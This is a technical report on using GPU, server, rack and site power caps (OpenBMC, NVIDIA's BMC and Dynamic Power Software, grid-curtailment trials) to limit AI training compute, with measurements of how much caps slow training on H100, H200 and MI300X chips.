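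OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers, accepts DCMI commands. In *Is there Intel node management support?*, a post to the project's mailing list, Deng (2019) noted that OpenBMC could already set and read a power cap. Its support for Node Manager was weaker, relying on a separate program that relayed messages to the Management Engine but didn't seem to cover every command.

A later change, described by Tran in *dcmi*, added the correction time, sampling period and exception action. OpenBMC now stores them as properties of an internal interface called `Power.Cap`, where other parts of the firmware can read them. Tran tested the change by setting values with ipmitool and reading them back. This test confirms that the BMC stores the settings, but not that a server using OpenBMC lowers its power or carries out the exception action.

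### Six kilowatts on a DGX B200

In the earlier DGX B200 example, a 6 kW server limit lowered the GPU's set point from 700 to 562 W. An administrator sets that limit with `ipmitool raw 0x3c 0x81 0x05 0x70 0x17`. The last two bytes give the limit in watts, lowest byte first, so `0x70 0x17` is hexadecimal 1770, or 6,000 W. This is NVIDIA's own command and not part of DCMI.

NVIDIA's instructions label the two bytes as highest first, but the example puts the lowest first. An administrator who followed the label would send 0x17 0x70 and request 28,695 W, which would not restrict the server. Reading the limit back with `ipmitool raw 0x3c 0x80 0x05` would reveal the mistake. In NVIDIA's example, this command returns 13,000 W, and a value above 12,000 W means that the feature is off.

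At 562 W each, the eight GPUs can draw 4,496 W, or 75% of the server's 6,000 W limit. The DGX B200 manual doesn't explain how the 562 W set point was calculated, but NVIDIA's example for the DGX H100 and H200 gives the GPUs 75% of the server's budget, the processors 10% and the memory 5%. The DGX B200 very probably uses the same GPU share, since an eighth of 75% of 6,000 W is 562.5 W.

Cutting the server's limit by 54%, from 13,000 to 6,000 W, lowers each GPU's limit by only 20%, from 700 to 562 W. If the GPUs had started at 1,000 W, the maximum in the example, their limit would have fallen by 44%. The percentage loss of compute would be smaller than the cut in each GPU's limit, because a chip's speed falls more slowly than its power.

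The BMC's method of dividing the power is also called Node Manager and also uses domains and policies, but it is NVIDIA's own and can limit GPUs. Each domain sets a minimum and maximum power for the server, and its policies give the GPUs, the processors and the memory each a percentage of the budget and a ceiling in watts. An administrator can create a domain through Redfish, but the BMC rejects it if the percentages add up to more than 100. NVIDIA's template for a custom domain gives the GPUs 70%, which at 6 kW would be 525 W for each of eight GPUs.

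As with DCMI, creating the domain may not be enough to put its policy into effect. In NVIDIA's sample reply, the new domain is "Enabled", but the field that shows whether its policy is in effect reads "Disabled". The BMC lists the active domain separately, and an administrator should check that listing.

The server may also lower its power limit without anyone requesting it. The DGX B200 has six power supplies, and read-only policies cap the server's power according to how many are working. Under the "Limp" policy, the server runs on two supplies and is capped at 6,000 W. A GPU set point of 562 W may therefore mean that several power supplies have failed. NVIDIA designed these caps to keep a server within what its remaining supplies can deliver. NVIDIA says the related redundancy setting on the DGX H100 has been off by default since firmware version 24.07.1.

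### What a regulator's server figure would mean

Suppose a regulator requires an operator to cap the power of each eight-GPU server. The table shows three ways to calculate the limit per GPU. The first two use the GPU shares in NVIDIA's examples. The third subtracts the power drawn by the rest of the server and assigns the remainder to the GPUs. In NVIDIA's sample telemetry from a nearly idle DGX B200, the fans, drives and other fixed parts drew 1,228 W and the processors and memory drew 441 W, a total of 1,669 W.

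| Server limit | GPUs get 70% | GPUs get 75% | GPUs get all but 1,669 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 W | 875 W | 937 W | 1,041 W |
| 8,000 W | 700 W | 750 W | 791 W |
| 7,000 W | 612 W | 656 W | 666 W |
| 6,000 W | 525 W | 562 W | 541 W |
| 5,000 W | 437 W | 468 W | 416 W |
| 4,000 W | 350 W | 375 W | 291 W |

A high server limit might not restrict the GPUs. An H100 can't draw more than 700 W, so if the eight GPUs in a DGX H100 get 75% of the server limit, the limit affects them only below about 7,470 W. NVIDIA's example gives a DGX H100 a maximum of 10,200 W, so a regulator could cut that by a quarter and leave every GPU at full power.

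At the upper end of the table, the operator can gain by giving the GPUs a larger share of the server's power. A DGX B200 limited to 8 kW, with 70% going to the GPUs, has a limit of 700 W per GPU. By keeping the processors and memory nearly idle, the operator could raise that to about 790 W per GPU, and the regulator would still measure 8 kW. Real workloads need some processor power and faster fans, so the gain would be somewhat smaller.

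At low server limits, the GPUs' share can leave too little power for the rest of the server. With a 6 kW limit and a 75% share, the GPUs may draw 4,500 W, which leaves 1,500 W for parts that already draw 1,669 W when nearly idle. If the GPUs use their full allowance, either the server exceeds 6 kW or the BMC has to reduce GPU power further. NVIDIA's sample values may come from more than one machine, so the exact limit at which this happens is uncertain, but anyone setting a deep cut should check the measured draw as well as the set points.

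A domain's minimum power limit also restricts how far the administrator can cut GPU power. NVIDIA's example of a "protection" domain for the DGX B200 has a minimum of 5,000 W. If the GPUs receive 75% of that, each gets 468 W. To bring the GPUs near their 200 W minimum, the administrator would need a custom domain with a lower minimum or a separate limit on each GPU.

The regulator would also have to specify where to measure the power. Intel's Node Manager lets an administrator limit either the power entering the server's power supplies or the direct-current power they deliver. The supplies lose some power as heat, so a server that meets a limit on the power delivered can draw more than that limit from the wall. NVIDIA's telemetry for the whole DGX server reports direct-current power, while an inspector's meter on the cable would normally measure the power entering the supplies.

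For these reasons, a rule about AI compute should set a limit per GPU and use the server limit as a second check. The lowest limit set on a GPU is the one that applies, so a 400 W limit on each GPU would hold even if the operator raised the GPUs' share of the server budget. The server limit would cover cases that GPU limits don't, such as extra accelerators added to the same machine. Where the hardware offers only a server limit, the rule would also have to fix the GPU share, and the regulator would need to measure each server model under a heavy GPU load before choosing the limit.

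## Setting the limit on a rack or a site

Servers get their power through shared equipment. The utility's feed enters the site, splits at distribution panels with circuit breakers, and ends at the racks, where power shelves convert alternating current into the direct current that servers use. A single limit near the utility feed would cover thousands of GPUs. But most of this equipment can only deliver power or cut it off, so slowing the GPUs still requires commands to the servers.

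### What a power shelf can do

A power shelf is a tray of power supplies that feeds all the servers in a rack. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, has a standard shelf with six 3 kW supplies and a 15 kW output, so the shelf can lose one supply and still carry its full load (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022, *Open Rack V3 Power Shelf*).

Each shelf has a monitoring module that reports to a controller for the rack or the site and can adjust the power supplies. The specification doesn't give the module a power limit to enforce. It also requires the shelf to keep working normally if the module fails, and a technician can pull the module out by hand while the rack is running. So even if a manufacturer added a power limit to the module, an outsider couldn't rely on it.

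Manufacturers describe their own shelves similarly. The computer maker Oxide calls its shelf "largely a passive backplane" in *Power Shelf and Controller*. The shelf's controller can measure the rack's power and turn individual supplies on and off, but Oxide doesn't list a cap in watts among the controller's functions. Advanced Energy's *ORV3 18 kW PMC Phase 2* (2026) describes a newer controller that monitors and manages the supplies through Redfish.

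NVIDIA's rack-scale systems work the same way on a larger scale. The GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 servers. According to the manual for Mission Control, NVIDIA's cluster-management software, the reference design has six power shelves of 33 kW each, 198 kW in total. NVIDIA's planning files allow the rack only 125 kW, so the shelves' capacity would not limit it. Mission Control reads each shelf's power, current and temperature through Redfish, but the manual's sample settings for a shelf list its power control as "none". For the next generation, Vera Rubin, the manufacturer Flex offers a 110 kW shelf, again with six supplies and one Redfish controller.

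The shelf readings would still help an inspector, because they include the power entering and leaving the supplies. In the manual's example, one shelf drew 3,735 W and delivered 3,567 W, a loss of 4.5% at a light load. With both numbers, an inspector could compare a limit on direct-current power with the reading from a meter on the cable. Mission Control can also show the current through each breaker. The sample breaker's current limit is listed as 0 A, which means the limit is unknown.

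Some newer power shelves also store energy. NVIDIA's GB300 supplies hold 65 joules per GPU, and NVIDIA measured a 30% lower peak draw from the grid while a rack trained a language model. The stored energy would run a 700 W GPU for less than a tenth of a second, so it flattens spikes without reducing compute. A limit on momentary peaks at the wall would therefore restrict a rack with these shelves less than an older one. A limit on average power over several seconds or more would restrict both equally.

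Mission Control can also switch off a whole rack, for instance when several of its liquid-cooled devices leak at once. The administrator can change the rules that trigger the shutdown.

An outsider could crudely cap a rack's power by removing some of its power shelves. With two of its six shelves left, a GB200 rack could draw at most about 66 kW. The remaining shelves would not slow the GPUs to keep them under that limit. If the servers' demand exceeded it, over-current protection would presumably shut the shelves down and the rack would lose power, so the operator would have to limit the GPUs by other means or accept crashes. A smaller circuit breaker would work the same way. An operator couldn't get around either measure with root access, but someone with a spare shelf or breaker could undo it, so the outsider would need seals or inspections.

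### The power brake

The emergency power brake, which at least halves a GPU's core clock, acts faster than an ordinary cap. Under a cap, the GPU repeatedly measures its power draw, compares it with the limit and lowers its clocks until the two match. The brake responds directly to a signal on a wire, without waiting for a measurement.

The brake reduces compute far more than a cap that solves the same problem. Suppose a server's power supply can deliver 35 W less per GPU than the GPUs are drawing. On the idealised 700 W chip, a 665 W cap would fix this by lowering the clock by about 2.4%. The brake would halve the clock and cut the chip's power to about 263 W, whether the overload was 35 W or 300 W per GPU.

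The brake halves the speed of every chip at once, but an outsider who wanted to use it as a lasting limit on compute would have to control the wire inside every server and keep the signal on. NVIDIA's telemetry lists the brake and the ordinary cap as separate reasons for a slowdown, so an inspector can tell from the logs which one slowed a chip.

### One budget for many servers

Oversubscription means connecting more servers to a breaker than it could supply at full power. If too many of them peak together, something has to reduce their power before the breaker trips. A breaker tolerates a small overload for minutes and a large one only briefly.

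Hierarchical capping arranges power controllers in the same tree as the breakers. Facebook, now Meta, described an early system called Dynamo in 2016. Its lowest controllers collected power readings from their servers every three seconds, and the controllers above them worked on a slower cycle. When a group approached its breaker's limit, the controller sent lower power limits to some of the servers, starting with those running the least important services. It lifted these limits only after power had fallen well below the level that triggered them, so that servers didn't keep switching between capped and uncapped.

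Microsoft's POLCA, published in 2023, applied the idea to GPUs that run language models. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) reports that POLCA's designers found that training strains a data center's power supply, while inference leaves more room. POLCA therefore targets inference clusters. It locks GPU clocks and caps GPU power when total power draw gets too high, and Microsoft estimated that this would let a cluster hold 30% more servers.

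*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) notes that POLCA's designers had to allow 40 seconds for an out-of-band command to take effect. In-band caps on the newer B200 take effect much sooner. Out-of-band control has also become faster. NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot*, a test procedure for GB200 and GB300 racks, calls for half of all BMC reads and writes to finish within 0.5 seconds and the slowest to finish in about one second.

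A treaty body that wants to slow training for months could use even the slowest of these systems, because those seconds matter mainly for protecting breakers. But it needs a limit that stays in place, and controllers built to share out power keep changing the limits.

### NVIDIA's controllers in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA now sells hierarchical capping as a way to fit more GPUs into a fixed power supply. The system groups servers into power domains. NVIDIA's *Concepts and Components* defines a domain as a set of servers that share a power source, usually behind a single breaker. Each domain has a budget that its servers' combined draw may not exceed.

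Power Reservation Steering (PRS) divides the domain's power budget among its GPUs. It lowers the limits on GPUs that are using less than their allowance and gives the difference to busier ones. NVIDIA's *Power Reservation Steering (PRS)* lists a default interval of 90 seconds between rounds. The domain's total stays within its budget while the limit on any one GPU goes up and down. NVIDIA advises customers to turn PRS off where exact power limits must hold, as they would under most rules about compute per GPU.

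If an administrator stops PRS for a domain, the last power limits stay in force until something else changes them, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Configuration*.

NVIDIA's broader product, Dynamic Power Software (DPS), models the site from the utility feed down to each GPU. The pilot procedure shows how it works in practice:

1. The operator describes the power tree to DPS: four racks, 72 servers and a total budget of 375 kW, which is what three GB200 racks would normally get.
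2. DPS sets aside power for equipment it can't control. On a GB200 rack, NVIDIA recommends 11,160 W for the nine switch trays that connect the GPUs.
3. DPS sends power limits to the servers' BMCs, and PRS moves the spare power to where the GPUs need it.
4. The operator compares the four managed racks with three unmanaged ones.

Each managed rack gets an average of 93.75 kW instead of 125 kW, a cut of 25%. NVIDIA aims for the four racks to produce more text than the three did, so total compute can rise even when the group's power is capped.

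DPS could also interfere with an outsider's limits. On B200 and GB200 systems it sets GPU limits through the same `EnvironmentMetrics` resource in the BMC that an outsider would use, as NVIDIA's interface documentation shows. The lowest limit wins when different channels set different limits, but the BMC's channel has only one set point, so DPS would presumably overwrite an outsider's 400 W with whatever its own policy allows. The outsider would also have to control the DPS policy, or keep DPS off those machines.

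In NVIDIA's *Power Policies*, a GPU limit in watts covers all the GPUs in a server together, so to hold eight GPUs to 400 W each, the administrator enters 3,200. Entering 400 would request 50 W per GPU, below the minimum the hardware accepts. A server with neither an assigned policy nor a fallback policy runs without any limit, although DPS counts it as drawing its maximum.

Few sites can depend on DPS yet, because NVIDIA offers it as a developer preview and tells customers not to use it in production outside authorised collaborations.

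### An interface for outside requests

DPS includes a component that lets a grid operator ask a data center to use less power. In NVIDIA's *NvGrid*, the operator schedules a load target for one or more of the site's electrical feeds, with start and end times. DPS then lowers the limits on the servers, reports whether the site has met the target, and restores the power afterwards.

This is the closest thing NVIDIA offers to a power limit that an outsider sets on a whole site, but a regulator would have to work around some of its properties. It reduces power only for jobs whose owners have allowed that, and if those jobs can't free enough power, it reports that the site hasn't complied. When two targets overlap, the most recent one applies, even if it is higher, so an operator with access to the scheduler could replace a strict target with a loose one.

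NvGrid treats a target of zero watts as an instruction to cancel the active targets, so a regulator who scheduled one to shut a site down would instead return the site to its default limit.

### Trials with grid operators

Emerald AI sells software called Conductor, which receives requests from the grid to adjust a data center's power use and selects which jobs to slow or pause. The company has tested it on working AI clusters. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Nature Energy has since published the paper, according to Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*. The main account of the second trial, at the cloud company Nebius in London, is *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute,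 with Emerald AI, Nebius and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales.

| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 256 A100 GPUs | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kW |
| Size of cut | 25% | 10% to 40% |
| Length | 3 hours | 2 to 10 hours for sustained cuts |
| Speed | 15-minute ramp, set by the utilities | 30% in under 40 seconds, 40% in about a minute |
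| Effect on jobs | Every job stayed within its agreed slowdown | Highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their performance during a 10-hour cut |

In Phoenix, two local utilities each set the terms for one event. Conductor could save power by capping GPUs with nvidia-smi on each server, pausing jobs, or giving a job fewer GPUs. On 1 May it used no caps and still cut power by 25%. On 3 May it combined caps with pausing. The trial is therefore good evidence that a cluster can follow an outside request, but weaker evidence about caps.

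The finding that no job broke its agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of the agreements allowed large slowdowns. The team sorted jobs into four tiers, which allowed throughput to fall by up to 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In one of the four job mixes, 20 of the 32 servers ran jobs in the 50% tier and 6 ran jobs in the 25% tier. Conductor could have cut that cluster's throughput by about 36% without breaking any agreement. The actual loss was probably smaller, since Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* that training jobs usually lose a smaller share of their speed than of their power.

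In the London trial, outsiders came closer to controlling the cluster. Staff at National Grid and EPRI entered requests through a web portal, some with no notice, and Conductor had no advance information on when jobs would start or finish. One test imitated the sudden loss of two power plants in August 2019. In another, the staff sent four requests within ten hours. Two of these demanded an immediate cut, and Conductor met them in under 30 and under 70 seconds.

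National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts more than 200 grid events in the London trial, whereas the white paper counts 22 events with a total of more than 200 power targets. Both report that the cluster met every target. The measurements were better than in Phoenix, where the team read GPU power from nvidia-smi. In London, Nebius also supplied readings from rack meters, some every 20 seconds, and Emerald AI used them to check its estimates of each rack's power draw.

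Nobody without a stake in the result has repeated either trial. Emerald AI wrote the software, chose the London workloads with Nebius and helped write up both trials. The investment arms of National Grid and NVIDIA own part of Emerald AI. The clusters were also small. EPRI and its partners announced a site in Virginia for 2026, called Aurora, with nearly 100 MW of power, about 770 times that of the London cluster. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) also lists a pilot in which the Californian utility Silicon Valley Power and a data center exchange messages about the load.

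### Why curtailment is a poor model for limiting training

These trials show that an AI cluster can reach a power level set by an outsider within about a minute, if the operator cooperates. Some jurisdictions, including Texas, already have laws requiring large sites to cut their power draw in an emergency. A regulator could ask for the same response to limit compute. But curtailment aims to save power while losing as little valuable work as possible, and the methods that achieve this would weaken a limit on compute.

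Part of the work only moves to another time. During the long cuts in London, Conductor postponed flexible jobs to off-peak hours. The cluster did less computing during the event and could catch up afterwards. A permanent limit would leave no off-peak hours for catching up.

Work can also move to another site. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Oracle's H100 cluster in Virginia sent 10% of its live inference traffic to Illinois during a winter peak. This reduced the load on Virginia's grid while users still got their answers. A regulator who limited one site would likewise have to cover the operator's other sites, including those in other countries.

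The effect of a site limit depends mostly on which jobs the operator slows. Conductor protects the jobs that the operator has marked as most important, and an operator with a large training run would probably mark that one. Suppose a 100 MW site spends 40 MW on such a run and 60 MW on other work. If a regulator orders a 40% cut, the operator can take all 40 MW from the other work and train at full speed. The limit would slow the run only if it fell below 40 MW, after the operator had stopped all other work. To slow the run earlier, the regulator would need to cap the GPUs it runs on.

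## How much a cap slows AI training

A power cap on the GPUs in a training run will slow the run, but how much depends on the chip, the model and how the operator has set up the job. The idealised 700 W chip described earlier would keep about 74% of its speed under a 400 W limit. In 2026 measurements of real GPUs training a language model under that limit, one chip kept 82% of its speed and another kept 65%.

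### Llama 3 on one server

Those two figures come from *AI Application Benchmarking*, which reports tests at the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center, a publicly funded university facility in Germany. The team continued the pre-training of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a large collection of documents. The collection here held about 30 million tokens, which are words and word fragments.

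The job ran on four GPUs in one server. The team measured throughput with all four at the same power limit, testing limits from 200 to 700 W in steps of 100 W. They left out each run's warm-up steps. The table gives tokens per second for each GPU, with the share of full-power throughput in brackets.

| Power limit | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 30,271 | 34,107 |
| 400 W | 24,853 (82%) | 22,286 (65%) |
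| 200 W | 9,699 (32%) | 8,915 (26%) |

Between 400 and 700 W, the H200 made 28,339 tokens per second at 500 W (83%) and 31,587 at 600 W (93%).

A training run that takes 90 days at full power would take about 110 days on H100s and 138 days on H200s if each GPU were capped at 400 W. At 200 W, it would take 281 days on H100s and 344 days on H200s. Real chips can still run at 200 W, probably because static power falls with voltage and memory draws less power when it is used less. The idealised chip would stop at that cap because its memory and static power alone add up to 200 W.

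The H100 and H200 have the same TDP and rated arithmetic speed, and differ mainly in memory. The H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, twice as much as the H100's in these servers. At high power limits, the H100 probably spends part of its time waiting for data, so extra watts add little. The H200 gets its data sooner and can use the extra power. At low limits, the H200's faster memory is a disadvantage because it draws more power, leaving less for arithmetic.

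The H200 is 13% faster than the H100 at full power, but a regulator who capped both chips at 400 W would make it 10% slower than the H100.

The Erlangen team ran the same sweep on three image models. ResNet-50 is an older classifier built from many small filters called convolutions. ViT-L/16 is a classifier that uses the transformer design, as language models do, and Stable Diffusion v2 generates images. The table shows the share of full-power throughput that each job kept.

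| Training job | H100 at 400 W | H100 at 200 W | H200 at 400 W | H200 at 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96% | 57% | 75% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 91% | 47% | 74% | 27% |
| ViT-L/16 | 85% | 38% | 72% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 32% | 65% | 26% |

A 400 W limit reduced the H100's throughput by 4% to 18%, depending on the job, and the H200's by 25% to 35%. The language model slowed the most on both chips, which helps a regulator whose target is language models. The gap between the chips widened quickly below 400 W. At 300 W the H100 kept 70% to 89% of its throughput on the three image models, while the H200 kept 48% to 52%.

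Power caps slowed AMD's MI300X more than the H100 on every job. Under a 400 W limit, the lowest it reliably stayed within, it trained Llama 3 at 78% of its speed at 750 W, and the image models at 61% or 62%. But the MI300X was much slower than its specifications suggest. At full power, its throughput in tokens per second was about half the H200's, which the Erlangen team suspects is due to immature software. Better software would probably keep its arithmetic units busier, and a cap would then slow it more.

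These tests left out the delays in real training runs that don't come from the GPU. The images were already in GPU memory, the measurements covered only active training steps, and the four GPUs were in one server, so they never had to wait for a network.

### The Emerald AI study

The largest set of measurements comes from Emerald AI, the company behind the Phoenix and London trials. Colangelo and colleagues made 131 training runs on H200s, in clusters of 8, 16 and 32 GPUs. All five authors work at the company, including its founder and CEO, Varun Sivaram, and it benefits from a finding that training tolerates power cuts well.

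They trained four open-weight models with 21 to 71 billion parameters. Two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, sends each token to 4 of 32 experts, so it uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token.

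The team ran pre-training and fine-tuning jobs for each model. Fine-tuning adapts an already trained model to a narrower purpose, and here it used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For each job, the team set a power limit with nvidia-smi, checked that it was in force, trained for 30 minutes and then repeated the job at another limit. The 8-GPU jobs ran at every 100 W step from 200 to 700 W, while most of the larger jobs ran only at 200, 500, 600 and 700 W.

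To compare jobs, the team defined a Power Flexibility Index. At each limit, they divide the share of GPU power that the cap removed by the share of throughput that the job lost:

(1 − P / P_max) / (1 − T / T_max)

P and T are the measured GPU power and throughput under the cap, and P_max and T_max are their values without a cap. The index is the average of this ratio over all caps below 700 W.

Suppose eight GPUs draw 5,600 W and train at 100,000 tokens per second without a cap. One cap cuts their power by 30%, to 3,920 W, and their speed by 20%, to 80,000 tokens per second. Dividing the power cut by the speed cut gives a ratio of 1.5. A lower cap cuts power by 50%, to 2,800 W, and speed by 45%, to 55,000 tokens per second, for a ratio of 1.11. The job's index is the average of the two ratios, about 1.31. An index above 1 means that the job lost a smaller share of its speed than of its power.

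Across 25 jobs, the index ranged from 1.10 to 2.67. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how much a 30% cut in GPU power would slow training, assuming the index is constant.

| Kind of job | Number of jobs | Median index | Throughput lost with 30% less power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models, pre-training and fine-tuning | 14 | 1.27 | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, pre-training | 7 | 1.43 | 21% |
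| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 4 | 2.10 | 14% |

This order favours anyone who wants to stop the creation of powerful new models, because pre-training is among the work a cap slows most, while the jobs it barely slows use little compute to adapt existing models. But the differences are less certain than the medians suggest. In the team's statistical tests, the only clear difference was between mixture-of-experts fine-tuning and the dense jobs, and the fine-tuning group contains only four jobs.

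### Why some jobs lose less

The index depends largely on how much a job relies on memory. Capping an H200's power lowers its core clock but barely changes its memory clock, so memory-bound jobs slow down less than compute-bound ones. Colangelo and colleagues found that jobs with more memory activity generally had a higher index, and that the mixture-of-experts models were more memory-active than the others.

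This explanation may not apply to AMD GPUs. In the Erlangen tests, the MI300X's memory clock changed with the power limit, so a cap on that chip could slow memory-bound work as well.

Emerald AI would like to know a job's index without running it at several power limits, because a customer's job cannot be stopped for experiments. So the team tried to predict the index from monitoring data that NVIDIA's tools already collect. The best predictor, the product of two measures of memory activity, explained about half of the variation when the team predicted each job from the other 24, but only a quarter when they predicted each category of job from the others. It had no predictive value within the 14 dense jobs. Monitoring data can therefore help distinguish a fine-tuning job on a mixture-of-experts model from other work, but it cannot forecast how much a cap will slow a particular dense pre-training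 run.

The operator's software settings also matter. PyTorch, the framework used for these jobs, has an optional compiler that makes a model's code run faster. When the team pre-trained Qwen3-32B, a dense model, on eight GPUs, the index was 1.51 with the compiler and 1.30 without it. With Llama 3.1 70B the effect was reversed, at 1.17 with the compiler and 1.26 without. For gpt-oss-20b, the index rose from 1.79 to 2.67 when the length of the text passages used in fine-tuning doubled. An operator under a cap could try such settings in turn and keep whichever trained fastest.

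### One average for mild and deep cuts

The index averages the effects of mild and severe caps, which differ greatly. The Erlangen results for Llama 3 on the H200 show this difference, assuming each GPU drew power equal to its limit.

| Power limit | Power removed | Throughput lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 14% | 7% | 1.93 |
| 500 W | 29% | 17% | 1.69 |
| 400 W | 43% | 35% | 1.24 |
| 200 W | 71% | 74% | 0.97 |

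The first 100 W of reduction slows training only a little, as the cube law predicts. At 200 W, the GPU has lost a slightly larger share of its compute than of its power, so each token takes about 9% more GPU energy than at 700 W. The four ratios average 1.46, near the top of the range of 1.17 to 1.51 that Colangelo and colleagues found when they pre-trained dense models on eight H200s. The two teams got similar numbers for similar work, and one of them had nothing to gain from the result.

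The bottom rows are a better guide to the effect of a deep cut than the average. In the Erlangen figures, the H200 lost 74% of its speed when its power was cut by 71%, while a published index of 1.27 might suggest a loss of 56%.

The average also depends on which limits it includes. Most of the 16- and 32-GPU jobs had no runs at 300 or 400 W, where the ratio is fairly low. When the team recalculated the 8-GPU results without those two limits, the index rose for all but one job, by a median of 11%. The highest and lowest published values also come from different sets of limits, with 2.67 from an 8-GPU job with six runs and 1.10 from a 16-GPU job with only three.

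### How far to trust the Emerald AI figures

The measurements look solid. The team repeated 14 of the set-ups, and both power and throughput typically agreed to within about half a percent. They also tested three models left out of the analysis, which gave indices between 1.18 and 2.13, with the mixture-of-experts models again the highest. They published the index of every job, including the unfavorable ones.

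Their comparison of chips is harder to reconcile with the Erlangen results. Six jobs repeated on H100s had almost the same index as on H200s, with a median difference of 3.5%, but in Erlangen a 400 W limit slowed the H200 nearly twice as much as the H100. Part of the gap may arise because the index uses measured power, and an H100 waiting for its memory may never reach 700 W. If it drew 550 W without a cap, a 400 W limit would remove 27% of its power, not 43%. With an 18% loss of throughput, the ratio of power removed to throughput lost would then be 1.5 instead of 2.4.

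Thirty-minute runs are long enough to measure steady speed, but real pre-training runs last weeks or months, during which machines fail and cooling varies. The study also averaged only the highest 10% of readings in each run, to exclude pauses for saving and testing the model. This treats capped and uncapped runs alike, but it ignores any slow steps that a cap might make more frequent. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, or any way of limiting the GPU other than nvidia-smi.

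The index counts only GPU power, which matters most to an outsider who measures power at the server or the wall. Suppose a server's eight GPUs draw 700 W each and its other parts draw 1,669 W, as in NVIDIA's sample telemetry. Cutting GPU power by 30% removes 1,680 W, or 23% of the server's total. A dense job with an index of 1.27 would lose about 24% of its throughput, so the cut would barely change the server's throughput per watt.

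### How the operator splits the work

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, and training it on one would take too long, so operators divide the work. They usually combine several methods:

- In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples.
- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the matrix multiplications within each layer of the model.
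- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU or group holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line.

Stages of a pipeline often have to wait for one another, which leaves idle gaps called bubbles. A GPU with bubbles in its schedule can run more slowly without delaying the other stages.

In *Characterizing Energy and Performance for Distributed Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Strati and Klimovic trained a dense model with 350 million parameters on eight A100 GPUs at ETH Zurich. They split the work in different ways and lowered the GPUs' core clocks from the maximum of 1,410 MHz. Training with four copies of the model and no pipeline was fastest at full clock speed, but it slowed substantially as the clocks fell. A four-stage pipeline slowed much less under moderate reductions.

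The slowdown under a cap depended on how many examples each GPU processed at a time, as well as on how the job was split across GPUs. A two-stage pipeline with two copies of the model slowed sharply with one example at a time but only a little with two. To tell which case applied, a regulator would need to know how the job used the GPUs, not just how many the operator had.

These results probably overstate how well a pipeline would withstand a power cap, because Zhang and colleagues lowered the clocks of the least busy stages first and slowed every stage only afterwards. A uniform power cap first limits the GPUs that draw the most power, which tend to be the busiest, and the whole pipeline can run only as fast as its busiest stage. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the training time of a larger one could be divided quite differently.

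An operator could still respond to a cap by switching to a more tolerant split, although the pipeline's lower speed at full power would reduce the gain. If the cap applies to a whole server rather than to each GPU, the operator could also use the Zurich method and cut power to the stages that wait most.

### One slow GPU can hold back the rest

In data-parallel training, each GPU processes its own examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then combine their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Engineers call a GPU that holds up the others a straggler.

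Suppose a job runs on 32 H200s, with 31 at 700 W and one limited to 400 W. If the limited GPU trains at 65% of full speed, as in Erlangen, and all 32 have equal shares of the work, the whole job runs at about 65% because the other 31 finish early and wait.

A GPU that gets too hot lowers its core clock, much as it does under a power cap. *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for finding slow machines in large training clusters, shows a GPU whose clock dropped by more than a quarter, from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz, as it warmed from 50 to 77 °C. Faulty power units and worn cables can have the same effect. One fix that *Guard* reports shortened the training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds, about 3%, which saves a lot of compute when thousands of GPUs take part in every step.

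To keep a training job slow, a power cap has to cover every GPU that could take part. Capping only a handful would slow the whole cluster for a day or so, until the operator's monitoring flagged the slow machines and the operator took them out of the job. Software like *Guard* exists to do this.

Once a cap slows training, synchronisation makes it harder for the operator to evade the cap without an outsider's knowledge. In a 32-GPU job, secretly lifting the limit on 31 GPUs would gain almost nothing, because they would still have to wait for the capped one. The operator would have to lift all 32 limits or give the capped GPU a smaller share of the work. Lifting the limits on only part of a cluster would otherwise help only if the operator could run a separate job on the uncapped GPUs.

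Each GPU sets its own clock, so GPUs under the same power cap don't run at exactly the same speed. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) found that GPUs performing identical matrix multiplications finished at different times. Uneven clocks caused only part of the difference, since some GPUs also lost time to idle cycles. Fixing all the GPUs at a lower clock reduced the time they spent waiting for each other more than any other clock setting, but it slowed training by up to 14%.

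A power cap limits the watts each chip can draw, and the chip's clock speed adjusts to stay within that limit. Chips that need a little more power for the same speed run slower under the cap, and in a synchronised job the other chips have to wait for them. A cap may therefore slow a large job slightly more than tests on a single GPU suggest. Locking the core clock would keep the chips at the same speed and make the slowdown easier to predict.

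A GPU power cap slows training less when other parts of the system are already causing delays. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) examined 350 training jobs and found stragglers, workers that lag behind the others, in most of their steps. These added about 32% to the training time. GPU computation caused none of them. The delays came mainly from the servers' CPUs and from network bandwidth, and 83% of the jobs had some steps in which a GPU communicated more slowly than the others.

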